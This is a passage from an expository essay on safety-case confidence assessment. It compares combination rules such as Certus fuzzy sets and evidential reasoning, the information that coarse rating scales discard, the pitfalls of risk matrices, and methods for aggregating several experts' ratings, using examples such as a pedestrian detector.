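If the knowledge is weaker, the assessor can still treat the claim as an assumption, as long as someone can enforce it or notice when it stops being true. The assessor classifies every other claim as "uncertain".

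"And" and "or" work as the minimum and maximum of the three values, with "uncertain" in the middle. The new rule concerns a step that has both a sub-argument A and a justification B, which is the reason for thinking that A supports the conclusion C:

C = A if B is true; otherwise C = uncertain.

A false justification does not make the conclusion false, since people can argue badly for something true.

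The worked example is a learned tool that finds cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool performs as well as an expert who inspects the real surface up close. The evidence compares the tool with experts who look at the same photographs, so the argument needs a justification that experts do as well with photographs as they do on site. Hafver and colleagues take the test evidence to be strong, and they accept the assumption that the photographs cover the planned inspection area because someone can check it. But experts may find more cracks on site than in photographs, and nobody knows whether they do, so both the justification and the top claim are uncertain.

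More test photographs would not change this answer, but an experiment in which experts examine the same cracks both ways might. Averaging the excellent test results with the doubt about the comparison might have hidden the problem.

The result does not depend on any scores, so relabelling cannot change it. Evidence can accumulate only within a claim at the bottom of the argument, where the assessor judges all the evidence at once. If the author lists five moderate tests under one claim, the assessor may decide that together they amount to strong knowledge. If each test instead has its own claim, all five are "uncertain", and joining them with "or" leaves the result "uncertain". The result therefore depends partly on how the author divides the evidence among claims.

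Hafver and colleagues defend this caution because they think nobody should accept an argument with unresolved uncertainties. An assessor who gets an "uncertain" result should, in their view, refine the argument. They mention a probabilistic version of their rule, P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B)), which would show which doubts matter most. It gives 0.77 when P(A) is 0.95 and P(B) is 0.6. They advise against using it because its result looks more precise than the knowledge behind it.

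They have not yet tested the method on real cases, and it may be too strict. In their 2026 analysis, Diemert and Weber counted the parts of six published safety cases. Five of the six report leftover doubts, with between 7 and 37 each. Unless the developers could turn all of these doubts into assumptions, all five top claims would probably be "uncertain", and a case with 7 minor doubts would get the same result as one with 37 serious ones.

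### Certus and fuzzy sets

In Certus, a small computer language for safety cases, the person who writes the argument also writes the rules for combining ratings. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, represent each word as a fuzzy set, which is a set that a value can belong to partly. Its membership function μ gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the word fits a number x on a scale of belief. For "high" confidence:

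- μ(x) = (x − 0.5)/0.1 between 0.5 and 0.6,
- μ(x) = 1 between 0.6 and 0.8,
- μ(x) = (0.9 − x)/0.1 between 0.8 and 0.9,
- μ(x) = 0 everywhere else.

A belief of 0.7 is fully "high", and one of 0.55 is "high" to degree 0.5. The degree measures how well the word fits a belief of exactly 0.55, not the chance that the belief is high. Fuzzy sets avoid the sharp boundaries of ranked nodes, where a tiny change in a number can move it from one word to the next.

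Someone still has to choose where the slopes begin and end. The current online documentation, *A Domain Specific Language for Confidence Assessment in Assurance Cases*, uses a scale from −1 for complete disbelief to 1 for complete belief. On this scale, "high" now fits fully from 0.5 to 0.8 and gradually stops fitting by 0.4 on one side and 0.9 on the other. The exact numbers matter less for rules that use only the nine built-in words, because those rules depend on the words' order. From lowest to highest, the words are "reject", "very opposed", "opposed", "skeptical", "uncertain", "low", "high", "very high" and "certain". The numbers become important when an author adds a new word, because the new word's shape determines its place among the nine.

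One rule in the documentation would suit claim A. If the track tests and the simulations are both rated at least "high", the claim is rated "very high". If both are at least "low", the claim is "low". Otherwise it is "uncertain". The software uses the first condition that applies.

This rule passes both tests, because it depends only on the order of the words and combines two "high" results into "very high". But that increase comes entirely from the author's judgement that two "high" results deserve a better word, and the language provides no way to check that judgement. The rule also has side effects that an author could easily miss. Two "certain" results give only "very high", and two "reject" results give "uncertain".

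Spelling out every combination quickly becomes impractical. With nine words, there are 81 combinations for two subclaims and 729 for three. Diemert and Weber estimate that writing out everything for an argument with about 350 elements would take 10,141 decisions, compared with 1,716 for the Toulouse method and 971 for a Bayesian network. They expect authors to use built-in shortcuts, which would reduce the total to about 390. In earlier analyses, 21% of the reasoning steps needed a custom rule.

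The shortcuts are MIN, MAX and FUSE. MIN and MAX are the minimum and maximum, with the strengths and weaknesses already described. FUSE brings back the problem Certus was meant to avoid, because in the 2025 paper it replaces the words with the integers 0 to 6 and averages them. It therefore assumes equal distances between the words and, like any other average, can reverse a ranking.

The assumption does not match the fuzzy sets in the current documentation. Suppose three subclaims are "very high" and two are "uncertain". If FUSE numbers the nine current words from 0 to 8, the average is (3 × 7 + 2 × 4)/5 = 5.8, and the nearest word is "high". But the documentation centres "very high" on about 0.75 and "uncertain" on 0, which gives an average of 0.45. That is closer to the middle of "low" (0.35) than of "high" (0.65).

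Agreeing evidence does not reinforce itself in FUSE, although the documentation also describes FUSE as "Dempster-Shafer style", which would lead an author to expect reinforcement. When Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, gave it up to five subclaims that were all "very high", it always returned "very high", as an average would.

### Spreading belief over the grades

An assessor who is unsure which of two grades to give can also divide belief between them. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) lets the assessor spread belief over five grades and leave some of it unassigned.

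The example is a hazard log, the record of everything that could go wrong with a system. To judge whether the log is trustworthy, an assessor answers questions from a railway checklist. To the question of whether different people wrote and verified the log, the assessor answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.8. To a second question about independence, the answer is "absolutely" with a confidence of 1. Each question has a weight of one half, so the calculation starts with 0.4 on "yes" and 0.5 on "absolutely", and then proceeds much like Dempster's rule:

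- "yes": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- "absolutely": 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- unassigned because of the assessor's doubt: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The remaining 0.45 comes from the weights and from the disagreement between the answers, and the method discards it. It then divides the other three amounts by their sum, 0.55, which gives 0.364 for "yes", 0.545 for "absolutely" and 0.091 unassigned. The final result also includes weaker answers to two questions about the team's competence. It puts 0.099 on "medium" confidence in the log, 0.452 on "high" and 0.281 on "very high", and leaves 0.168 unassigned.

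Nair and colleagues then summarise this result wrongly. They sort the five amounts of belief, find that the middle one is 0.099, and report "medium" confidence because that amount belongs to "medium". The median should be the grade at which the running total of belief passes one half. That grade is "high", even if all the unassigned belief goes to the bottom or the top of the scale. They also use the 0.099 to report "very low" confidence in the assessment itself, although the assessor assigned 83% of the belief, which is "very high" on their own scale.

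The distribution passes the relabelling test because the calculation never assigns scores to the grades. It also ignores their order, so it treats "yes" as conflicting with "absolutely" just as much as "definitely not" does. Someone still has to supply the weights and the amounts of belief as numbers.

Moderate evidence cannot add up to strong support here either. Under one of the method's axioms, a grade that no answer received gets no belief in the combined result. If two equally weighted answers each put 0.8 on "medium", combining them raises the belief in "medium" to 0.853 and still puts nothing on "high".

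A weak item no longer hides improvements elsewhere, but strong items can now outweigh it. If nine of ten equally weighted hazards are "very high" and the tenth is "very low", the tenth gets only 6.6% of the belief. The split ratings of the pedestrian detector are better preserved. With equal weights for the five assessors, claim A stays entirely "tolerable", while claim B (that the detector does not mistake other objects for pedestrians) gets 37% "rejectable" and 63% "acceptable". Readers can see the disagreement and have to decide how to handle it.

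Nair and colleagues evaluated their software by asking users whether they would accept it. That is a sensible way to check whether people can work with the method, but it doesn't show whether the method's answers are right.

### Accumulating doubt

There is a good case for taking the minimum. It would have given Yamamoto's network with no encryption a rating of "strongly unsatisfied", and where any one hazard can kill someone, good work on the others should not make up for neglecting it. Taking the maximum also gives some protection against double counting. If five assessors all rely on the same test report, their agreement does not count as five separate pieces of evidence.

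But the minimum is not cautious when a claim needs many subclaims that are each slightly doubtful. The chance that all of them are true can be no higher than the chance of the least likely one. The minimum therefore corresponds to the most optimistic possibility, in which all the doubts coincide. Diemert's tests show how far this can be from the result for independent subclaims:

| Belief in each of five subclaims | Probability that all are true | Probability that at least one is true | Certus MIN, MAX or FUSE |
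|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, "very high" | 0.59 | 0.99999 | "very high" |
| 0.5, "uncertain" | 0.03 | 0.97 | "uncertain" |
| 0.1, "very opposed" | 0.00001 | 0.41 | "very opposed" |

Diemert counts the stability of the last column as a virtue because he argues that confidence in the system should not fall when engineers split one broad hazard into five narrower ones. He is right, but multiplication gives 0.59 only because each narrow hazard was assigned the 90% confidence that applied to the broad one. Someone who is 90% sure that the broad hazard is under control should be about 98% sure of each of five independent parts, because 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. Certus gives a sensible answer after the split, but it gives the same answer for five unrelated hazards at 90% each, where the real chance that all are under control is 59%.

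*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto in which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced their method, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon but also suggests that 15 to 25 "highs" should combine to "medium". Taking the minimum rating cannot produce this result, and neither can any fixed rule that combines ratings two at a time. If two "highs" make a "high", so do twenty-five, and if they make a "medium", the rating drops far too early.

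A Certus author could write a rule that lowers the combined rating when twenty subclaims are all rated "high", provided that a single step combines all twenty. But to justify choosing twenty rather than five, the author needs some idea of how much doubt a "high" allows. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 54% when each "high" means a 97% probability, and 82% when it means 99%.

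## How much information a rating scale discards

An assessor who rates both a 97% and a 99% probability as "high" discards a difference that can determine whether it is reasonable to believe that twenty subclaims are all true. We can measure the loss in bits, in forecasting accuracy, or by its effect on decisions, and a loss that looks trivial on one measure can be serious on another.

### Bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing among n equally likely options conveys log₂ n bits, so a rating on a four-word scale conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Cyra and Górski's pair of scales, which allows 21 distinct opinions, conveys at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. A whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 conveys at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

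Assessors reach these limits only if they use every option equally often. If the share of ratings that go to word i is fᵢ, the average information is

H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ.

Suppose 70% of an organisation's ratings are "tolerable", 20% are "acceptable", and the two lower words get 5% each. A rating then conveys 1.26 bits on average. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. On a four-word scale, this could leave only two words in regular use, and a rating would then convey at most one bit.

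A measure in bits gives every distinction equal weight. The step from 50% to 51% counts as much as the step from 99% to 100%, although the second may matter far more for safety.

### Forecasting accuracy

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

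Suppose an assessor's probability p is calibrated, so that events given probability p happen a share p of the time. If someone replaces p with a rounded value q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the score without rounding, so rounding adds the square of the rounding error. Now divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal categories and replace each probability with the midpoint of its category. If the probabilities are evenly spread, the average squared distance from the midpoint is one-twelfth of the squared width, so the added loss is

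(1/k)²/12 = 1/(12k²).

Rounding each probability to the midpoint of its category adds an average of 1/192 (0.0052) to the expected Brier score with four equal categories, and 1/588 (0.0017) with seven. Without rounding, the expected score is p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over evenly spread probabilities, so four categories make the score 3.1% worse and seven make it 1.0% worse.

The loss is larger for good assessors of well-understood systems, because they do not spread their probabilities evenly. An assessor who correctly gives 0.99 to each of a long series of claims scores 0.0099. Rounding each 0.99 to 0.875, the midpoint of the top quarter, adds 0.0132 and more than doubles the score.

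### Decisions

People might call both a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million chance of failure "very unlikely". If a failure would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $100,000 in the first case and $100 in the second. A $10,000 safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying only in the first case, but the person who controls the budget can't tell from the label which case applies.

This mistake barely changes the Brier score. Stating one in a million when the true chance is one in a thousand adds about 0.000001 to the expected score. An organisation could therefore test its scale this way, find almost no loss of accuracy, and still spend its safety budget on the wrong risks.

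A coarse scale can discard nothing that matters. If the only decision is whether to accept a claim, and the acceptance threshold is 0.99, a two-word scale, which carries one bit, is enough, provided the boundary between the words is at 0.99. Weather services face a similar problem when they forecast a "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) recommends assessing such forecasts by how well they separate events from non-events at the category boundaries. It makes sense to put the boundaries of a safety scale where decisions change.

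### Why later calculations cannot restore the loss

Any calculation that uses only the rating must give the same result for two claims with the same rating. Suppose half of the claims that a calibrated assessor calls "acceptable" have a 0.99 probability of being true, and the other half 0.91. An analyst can represent the rating as 0.95, a range, a fuzzy set or a belief function, but each treats these claims alike. At a threshold of 0.99, the assessor would have accepted half of the claims, but an analyst using only the rating has to accept all or none.

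The best single number here is 0.95, because 95% of "acceptable" claims turn out true. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the general result that assigning each category its observed frequency produces the lowest Brier score of any relabelling of the categories. The remaining loss, which no choice of numbers can remove, is 0.04², or 0.0016, in this example.

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell extends the point to decisions. A signal is "garbled" when someone produces a new signal from it, perhaps adding noise, without looking at the facts again. A rating is a garbled version of the assessor's belief, and a score calculated from the rating is a garbled version of the rating. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains that garbling can't improve a decision-maker's expected results in any decision, and may worsen them. This assumes that the decision-maker uses the information rationally,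 so someone who trusts a score too much because it has decimals might decide better without them.

An analyst can still find new information by reading the test reports or asking the assessor again, but both take more work than writing down the number in the first place.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The formula for the Brier loss assumes calibrated, evenly spread probabilities, and human judgements may be neither. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured the loss in 888,328 real forecasts. In these forecasts, 1,832 people answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015.

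Participants gave their forecasts as percentages. The researchers rounded each one to the midpoint of a category and compared the Brier scores before and after, question by question. Two categories stood for phrases such as "we judge", which tell a reader only that something is probably true, and three stood for low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried seven equal categories and the seven unequal ones in the American intelligence codebook. The table shows how much worse the scores became on the median question:

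| Forecasters | Codebook's seven categories | Seven equal | Three equal | Two equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| "Superforecasters" (top 2% each year) | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters, who were the best forecasters, lost the most. Their average loss is even larger, at 562% for two categories, but the medians are a better guide. The average is taken over the percentage change on each question, and when the superforecasters scored almost zero on a question, a small absolute change can be an enormous percentage change.

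The placement of the category boundaries mattered as well as their number. Both seven-category scales can carry 2.8 bits, but superforecasters lost 10.2% on the scale with equal categories and only 1.7% on the codebook's scale, whose categories are narrow near 0 and 100%.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories at which the loss was no longer statistically detectable. This number averaged 11.3 for superforecasters. For a non-superforecaster of average accuracy and age, their simplest regression gives between three and four, about what a four-word scale provides. The true figure may be higher, since a loss is harder to detect in people who answered few questions. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning raised the number by about two-thirds of a category, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

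These results may not carry over directly to safety assessment. A computer did the rounding, but an assessor who picks a word may also misuse it, so more information could be lost in practice. The forecasts were about political events that were settled within months, whereas many safety claims are never settled so clearly. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so the study provides no evidence about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

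### Risk matrices

Safety engineers often combine two coarse ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell gives a risk rating, such as "low", "medium" or "high". In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that these ratings can be higher for a smaller risk than for a larger one.

Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from the American military standard MIL-STD-882C. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour. Another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category, "frequent". A one-ounce leak has "negligible" severity, so the matrix rates the first risk "medium". A ten-pound leak is at least "marginal", so the second is "high". But the first machine leaks

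1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week,

more than five times as much as the second. One could object that a sudden spill does more damage per pound than a slow drip. That might justify the ranking, but the matrix did not arrive at it that way. It ranked the drip lower because "frequent" has no upper limit, so five leaks an hour and one a week count the same.

Better categories reduce the problem but don't remove it. If risk is probability times severity, points with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow that curve, as the blog Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Cox therefore set two weaker conditions. Every risk in the top category should exceed every risk in the bottom one, and a small increase in probability and severity should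 not move a risk straight from bottom to top. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets both conditions, with green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere.

Even this matrix misranks some risks. If both axes run from 0 to 1 and the categories are equally wide, green covers risks up to 0.33, yellow runs from 0.11 to 0.67, and red starts at 0.44. A yellow risk of 0.12 can therefore rank above a green one of 0.30. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

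A matrix can do worse than a coin toss when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Take a two-by-two matrix with both axes cut at 0.5, and suppose that probability always equals 0.75 minus severity:

| Severity | Probability | Matrix rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

On this line, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. Real risks will not lie on a straight line, but the general pattern is common because organisations work hardest to prevent the most severe events.

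Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for such reversals in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. More severe infections were rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. One "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix correctly ranked the "medium" infections above the "low" ones. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial data points. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions without determining them, which seems fair for a first sorting of hazards. Their findings are less reassuring when a rating directly determines how much safety work a product gets.

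Under ISO 26262, engineers at carmakers rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability, and the sum of the three scores sets an integrity level from A to D, with stricter development requirements at each higher level. In the standard's examples, exposure class 2 covers situations that arise a few times a year for most drivers, and class 3 covers those that arise once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that arises eight times a year fits neither description well, but for the most severe and least controllable hazards, the choice of class determines whether the level is B or C. Krisper says that moving a borderline hazard from D to C halves the development effort.

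### What else a label leaves out

A more precise number would not supply all the information a rating leaves out. In the pedestrian example, two assessors called claim B (that the detector does not mistake other objects for pedestrians) "rejectable", and three called it "acceptable". The two who rejected it may have seen the detector mistake a poster at a bus stop for a person, while the others never opened that test report. Or all five may have seen the failure and disagreed about its importance. The developer should circulate the report in the first case and settle the acceptance criterion in the second, but can't tell which case applies from the five ratings, and couldn't tell from five percentages either.

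The reasons also help a reader judge the assessor. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) describes a model that predicts who is a good forecaster from the language of their written justifications. A human reviewer can similarly check whether an assessor noticed the gaps in a test, but only if the assessor wrote down their reasons.

Ratings also hide shared evidence. When all five assessors call claim A "tolerable", the rating doesn't show whether they relied on the same simulator report. If they did, one fault in the simulator would undermine all five opinions.

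Finally, a label does not record what evidence would change the assessor's rating. Two assessors may both rate a single-camera detector "tolerable", one because the results of wet-road tests are not yet in, and the other because they think no single-camera detector deserves better. Successful wet-road tests would make only the first rating out of date.

### When finer categories record noise

More detail is useful only if the assessor can supply it. When Cyra and Górski's students rated the same conclusion twice, their two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 step. Suppose an assessor's settled opinions are spread evenly over four words, but each rating has only a half chance of being the right word and is otherwise a neighbouring one. Two ratings of the same claim would then typically differ by 0.87 of a step, which is within the students' range. Each rating would convey only 0.70 bits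 about the settled opinion, compared with 2 bits if the assessor always picked the right word.

Splitting the categories would help very little. Suppose the assessor's opinion varies so much that two readings of it typically differ by one category. Rounding to the category's midpoint then leaves a typical error of 0.76 of a category's width. Halving every category only reduces that to 0.72 of the original width, because most of the error comes from the assessor's inconsistency. The safety consultancy Primatech accordingly advises companies to match the number of levels on a risk matrix to what their staff can tell apart.

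Rounding can even improve accuracy. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out its effect for weather and climate forecasts. Let V be the variance of the forecasts within a category, and C their covariance with the outcomes. Replacing each forecast with the category's average forecast changes the Brier score by

2C − V.

If the forecasts are calibrated, C equals V and rounding makes the score worse by V. If the variation within the category is noise, C is zero and rounding improves the score by V. Rounding leaves the score unchanged when C is half of V, which means that the event happens only five percentage points more often when the forecast is ten points higher.

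In their own example, grouping forecasts of tropical Pacific sea temperatures into few categories made the score up to 25% worse, so the detail was mostly real. The political forecasts give some evidence that rounding can help. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all participants' most extreme forecasts (below 15% or above 85%), the score improved by 0.5% on the median question. It improved by 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which penalises misplaced certainty more heavily. Rounding made the superforecasters' extreme forecasts worse under both scores.

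An organisation therefore has good reason to check its assessors' consistency before adding categories, but less reason to discard numbers it already has. A reader can round "83%", or move it towards the middle if the assessor tends to be overconfident, but cannot recover it from "high". Averaging several detailed ratings also partly cancels their random errors.

### Designing a better scale

The simplest improvement is to ask experts for a number as well as a word, as Friedman and colleagues recommend for foreign policy analysis. For rare events, the scale should also be logarithmic, so that each category covers the same ratio instead of the same difference. The UK Ministry of Defence's guide *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the example of a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year.

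The four words for the pedestrian detector could cover the chance that the claim is false, like this:

| Word | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| Rejectable | More than 10% |
| Opposable | 1% to 10% |
| Tolerable | 0.1% to 1% |
| Acceptable | Less than 0.1% |

This scale still carries at most 2 bits, but two of its boundaries fall at acceptance thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99, so it loses no information needed for decisions at those thresholds. It would be a poor choice for early research, when most claims would be rated "rejectable". Using it also requires assessors to have enough evidence to tell a doubt of 0.5% from one of 0.05%, which they often lack.

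Logarithmic bands also limit ordering errors in a risk matrix. If both axes use bands a factor of ten wide and engineers add the band numbers, the sum can put two risks in the wrong order only when they differ by less than a factor of ten. The two fuel leaks differ by a factor of 5.25, and bands divided at powers of ten (in leaks per week and pounds per leak) would still put them in the wrong order. Engineers who know the amounts should multiply them instead.

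Ranges suit measurable quantities, such as the detector's miss rate. An assessor might give a median of 4% and a 90% range from 2% to 8%. If the logarithm of the miss rate follows a bell curve, there is a 91% chance that the rate is below the 7% limit. If the company later tightens the limit to 5%, an analyst can recalculate the chance as 70% without asking the assessor again. Krisper favours ranges and full distributions over categories because they carry the assessor's uncertainty through later calculations. Ranges and distributions take more time and training, and the assessor's answers may still be too narrow.

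A range is less useful for a claim that is either true or false. If an assessor thinks the probability that the claim is true is between 0.90 and 0.98, with every value equally likely, a single decision to accept or reject it should depend on the average, 0.94. The width of the range matters mainly for deciding whether to run another test.

None of these formats records why the assessor chose the rating. To record the reason, the form needs a line or two of text naming the evidence and the result that would change the assessor's mind. A critic of claim B might write: "Rejectable. Braked for a bus-stop poster in simulator run 12. Would reconsider after retraining and 500 clean passes." No formula can average such notes, and people sometimes invent reasons for a judgement they made by instinct. But a colleague can check run 12, and the developer knows which test to run next.

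## Combining ratings from several experts

The company that built the pedestrian detector has to make a single decision about each claim from five assessors' ratings. All five rated claim A (that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to brake) "tolerable". For claim B (that it does not mistake other objects for pedestrians), two chose "rejectable" and three "acceptable". B has the higher median rating, but its lowest rating is worse than A's. With "rejectable" scored as 0 and "acceptable" as 1, A has the higher average only if "tolerable" is scored above 0.6.

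### Rules that use only the order

It helps to sort each claim's ratings from best to worst:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Claim B | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Rejectable | Rejectable |

The median is the rating in third place and the minimum is the one in fifth. Relabelling that keeps the words in order does not change which rating either one picks. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) proves a converse for rules that treat all judges alike, return any unanimous grade, respond in the right direction when judges raise their grades, and never jump after a tiny change in the grades. Among these rules, only those that always pick the same place in the sorted list give consistent results under such relabelling.

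A panel of five therefore has only five rules of this kind. The first three favour B and the last two favour A. A board that refuses to put numbers on the words must still choose a place in the list, and that choice determines whether A or B ranks higher.

The median doesn't reflect how bad the ratings below it are. If the two critics of claim B had said "tolerable" instead of "rejectable", its median would still be "acceptable". But if one of its three supporters changed to "rejectable", the median would fall from the top of the scale to the bottom. The minimum depends only on the harshest assessor's rating, and it gets stricter as the panel grows. If each assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly calling a sound claim "rejectable", independently of the others, the minimum will be "rejectable" 23% of the time with a panel of five and 64% with a panel of twenty.

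Using the rating at a fixed rank, such as the median, also limits what an assessor can gain by exaggerating. Any assessor who hasn't already chosen the worst word can lower an average by choosing it, but an assessor whose honest rating is below the median can't lower the median by choosing a worse word. The minimum offers less protection, since any assessor can lower it to the bottom of the scale.

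### Majority judgement

Balinski and Laraki developed majority judgement, a full method for grading and ranking based on the median. With an odd number of judges, the result is the middle grade. With an even number, it is the lower of the two middle grades. Francis Galton had proposed averaging the two in 1907, but verbal grades can't be averaged until someone assigns them numbers. Balinski and Laraki choose the lower grade because it rewards agreement. Under this rule, a candidate whose grades all fall strictly between another candidate's two middle grades always ranks above that other candidate.

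When a panel is split, an even number of ratings can change which claim ranks higher. Suppose a sixth assessor joins and rates claim A "tolerable" and claim B "rejectable". The two middle ratings of B are now "acceptable" and "rejectable", so B's result is "rejectable" and A moves ahead of B.

Ties are common because the scale is short. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) points out that with six possible grades, at least two of any seven candidates must share a result. On a four-word scale, at least two of any five claims must share one. To break a tie, majority judgement removes one copy of the shared middle grade from each candidate, finds the new middle grades, and repeats until they differ. Two candidates stay tied only if their sets of grades are identical.

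Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, describe a Paris jury of six that used the method in 2015 to rank students for doctoral fellowships. Two of the students had these grades:

- Student B: one "excellent", four "very good", one "good".
- Student C: two "excellent", two "very good", one "good", one "passable".

B and C both have "very good" as their middle grade. Removing one "very good" from each leaves five grades, with "very good" still in the middle. After a second removal, the lower of the two middle grades is "very good" for B and "good" for C, so B ranks higher. C would have won a head-to-head vote, because three jurors graded C higher, two graded B higher and one graded them the same.

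The tie-break can give results that a safety board would dislike. Suppose twenty assessors rate two claims about the detector, one about night driving and one about rain:

| | Opposable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Rain | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Both claims have a median grade of "tolerable". Majority judgement puts night ahead because removing ratings from the middle outwards reaches one of its eight "acceptable" ratings before any of its seven "opposable" ones. A different tie-break, which *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) calls typical judgement, subtracts the share of grades below the median from the share above. Night then scores 0.05 and rain, which nobody opposed, scores 0.10, so rain comes first. Another option is to ask assessors to rank the claims they rated equally, as *A new approach to grant review assessments* proposes for research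 funding.

### When assessors mean different things by the words

Majority judgement assumes that "tolerable" means the same to everyone on the panel. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* gives an example in which graders use different thresholds. Jack and Jill each take two tests, one graded by Mr. Easy and the other by Ms. Measly. Mr. Easy gives a B for anything from 60%, while Ms. Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for 65%. Jack gets two Bs, for 63% from Easy and 88% from Measly. Jill gets a B for 89% from Easy and a D for 64% from Measly. Jill has the higher average mark, but anyone who sees only the letters will prefer Jack.

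If nothing is known about how the assessors use the words, the only safe information is how each of them ranks the claims. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is too little. His theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each of a finite number of people, ties allowed, and produce a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for such a rule, given here for assessors and claims:

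- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every assessor ranks one claim strictly above another, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no assessor whose strict preferences always appear in the result, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for any two claims depends only on how the assessors rank those two.

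If there are more than two claims, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Majority voting on each pair of claims fails the second condition. Suppose three assessors rank claims about the detector's performance at night, in rain and in glare. From highest to lowest, the first ranks them night, rain, glare; the second ranks them rain, glare, night; and the third ranks them glare, night, rain. Night then beats rain, rain beats glare, and glare beats night, each by two votes to one.

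The theorem doesn't apply to claims A and B alone, because there are only two of them. Three assessors rated B higher and two rated A higher, so a majority vote on the rankings favours B. The theorem also doesn't apply to grades with a shared meaning, because these contain more information than rankings. With an odd number of assessors, ranking claims by their median grade meets all five conditions, restated for grades. But Morreau proves that if each assessor might set the boundaries between grades anywhere, no rule that meets Arrow's conditions can be relied on to reflect what the panel really thinks. A company therefore has to either make sure that its assessors use the words the same way, for instance by printing probability ranges on the form, or find out how their usage differs.

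### Estimating each assessor's cut-points

Statisticians have a standard model for this, known as the cumulative or ordered probit model. Jackman, in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, traces it to biostatistics in 1957 and to two political scientists who brought it into the social sciences in 1975. It assumes that each claim j has a hidden strength sⱼ. Assessor i perceives this strength with some random error and compares it with three personal cut-points, which mark the boundaries between the four words. If the errors follow a standard bell curve, and the words are numbered from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best, then

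P(rating at most k) = Φ(cᵢₖ − sⱼ),

where cᵢₖ is the assessor's cut-point between words k and k + 1, and Φ(x) is the area under the bell curve to the left of x. The probability of a particular word is the difference between two neighbouring values of Φ, as Kurz (2021), in *Notes on the Bayesian cumulative probit*, explains.

Here are two invented assessors rating the same claim, which has a strength of 0.5:

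| Assessor | Cut-points | Rejectable | Opposable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 2% | 14% | 34% | 50% |
| Strict | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% |

An "acceptable" from the strict assessor is stronger evidence for a claim than one from the lenient assessor, and the model accounts for this when estimating the claim's strength.

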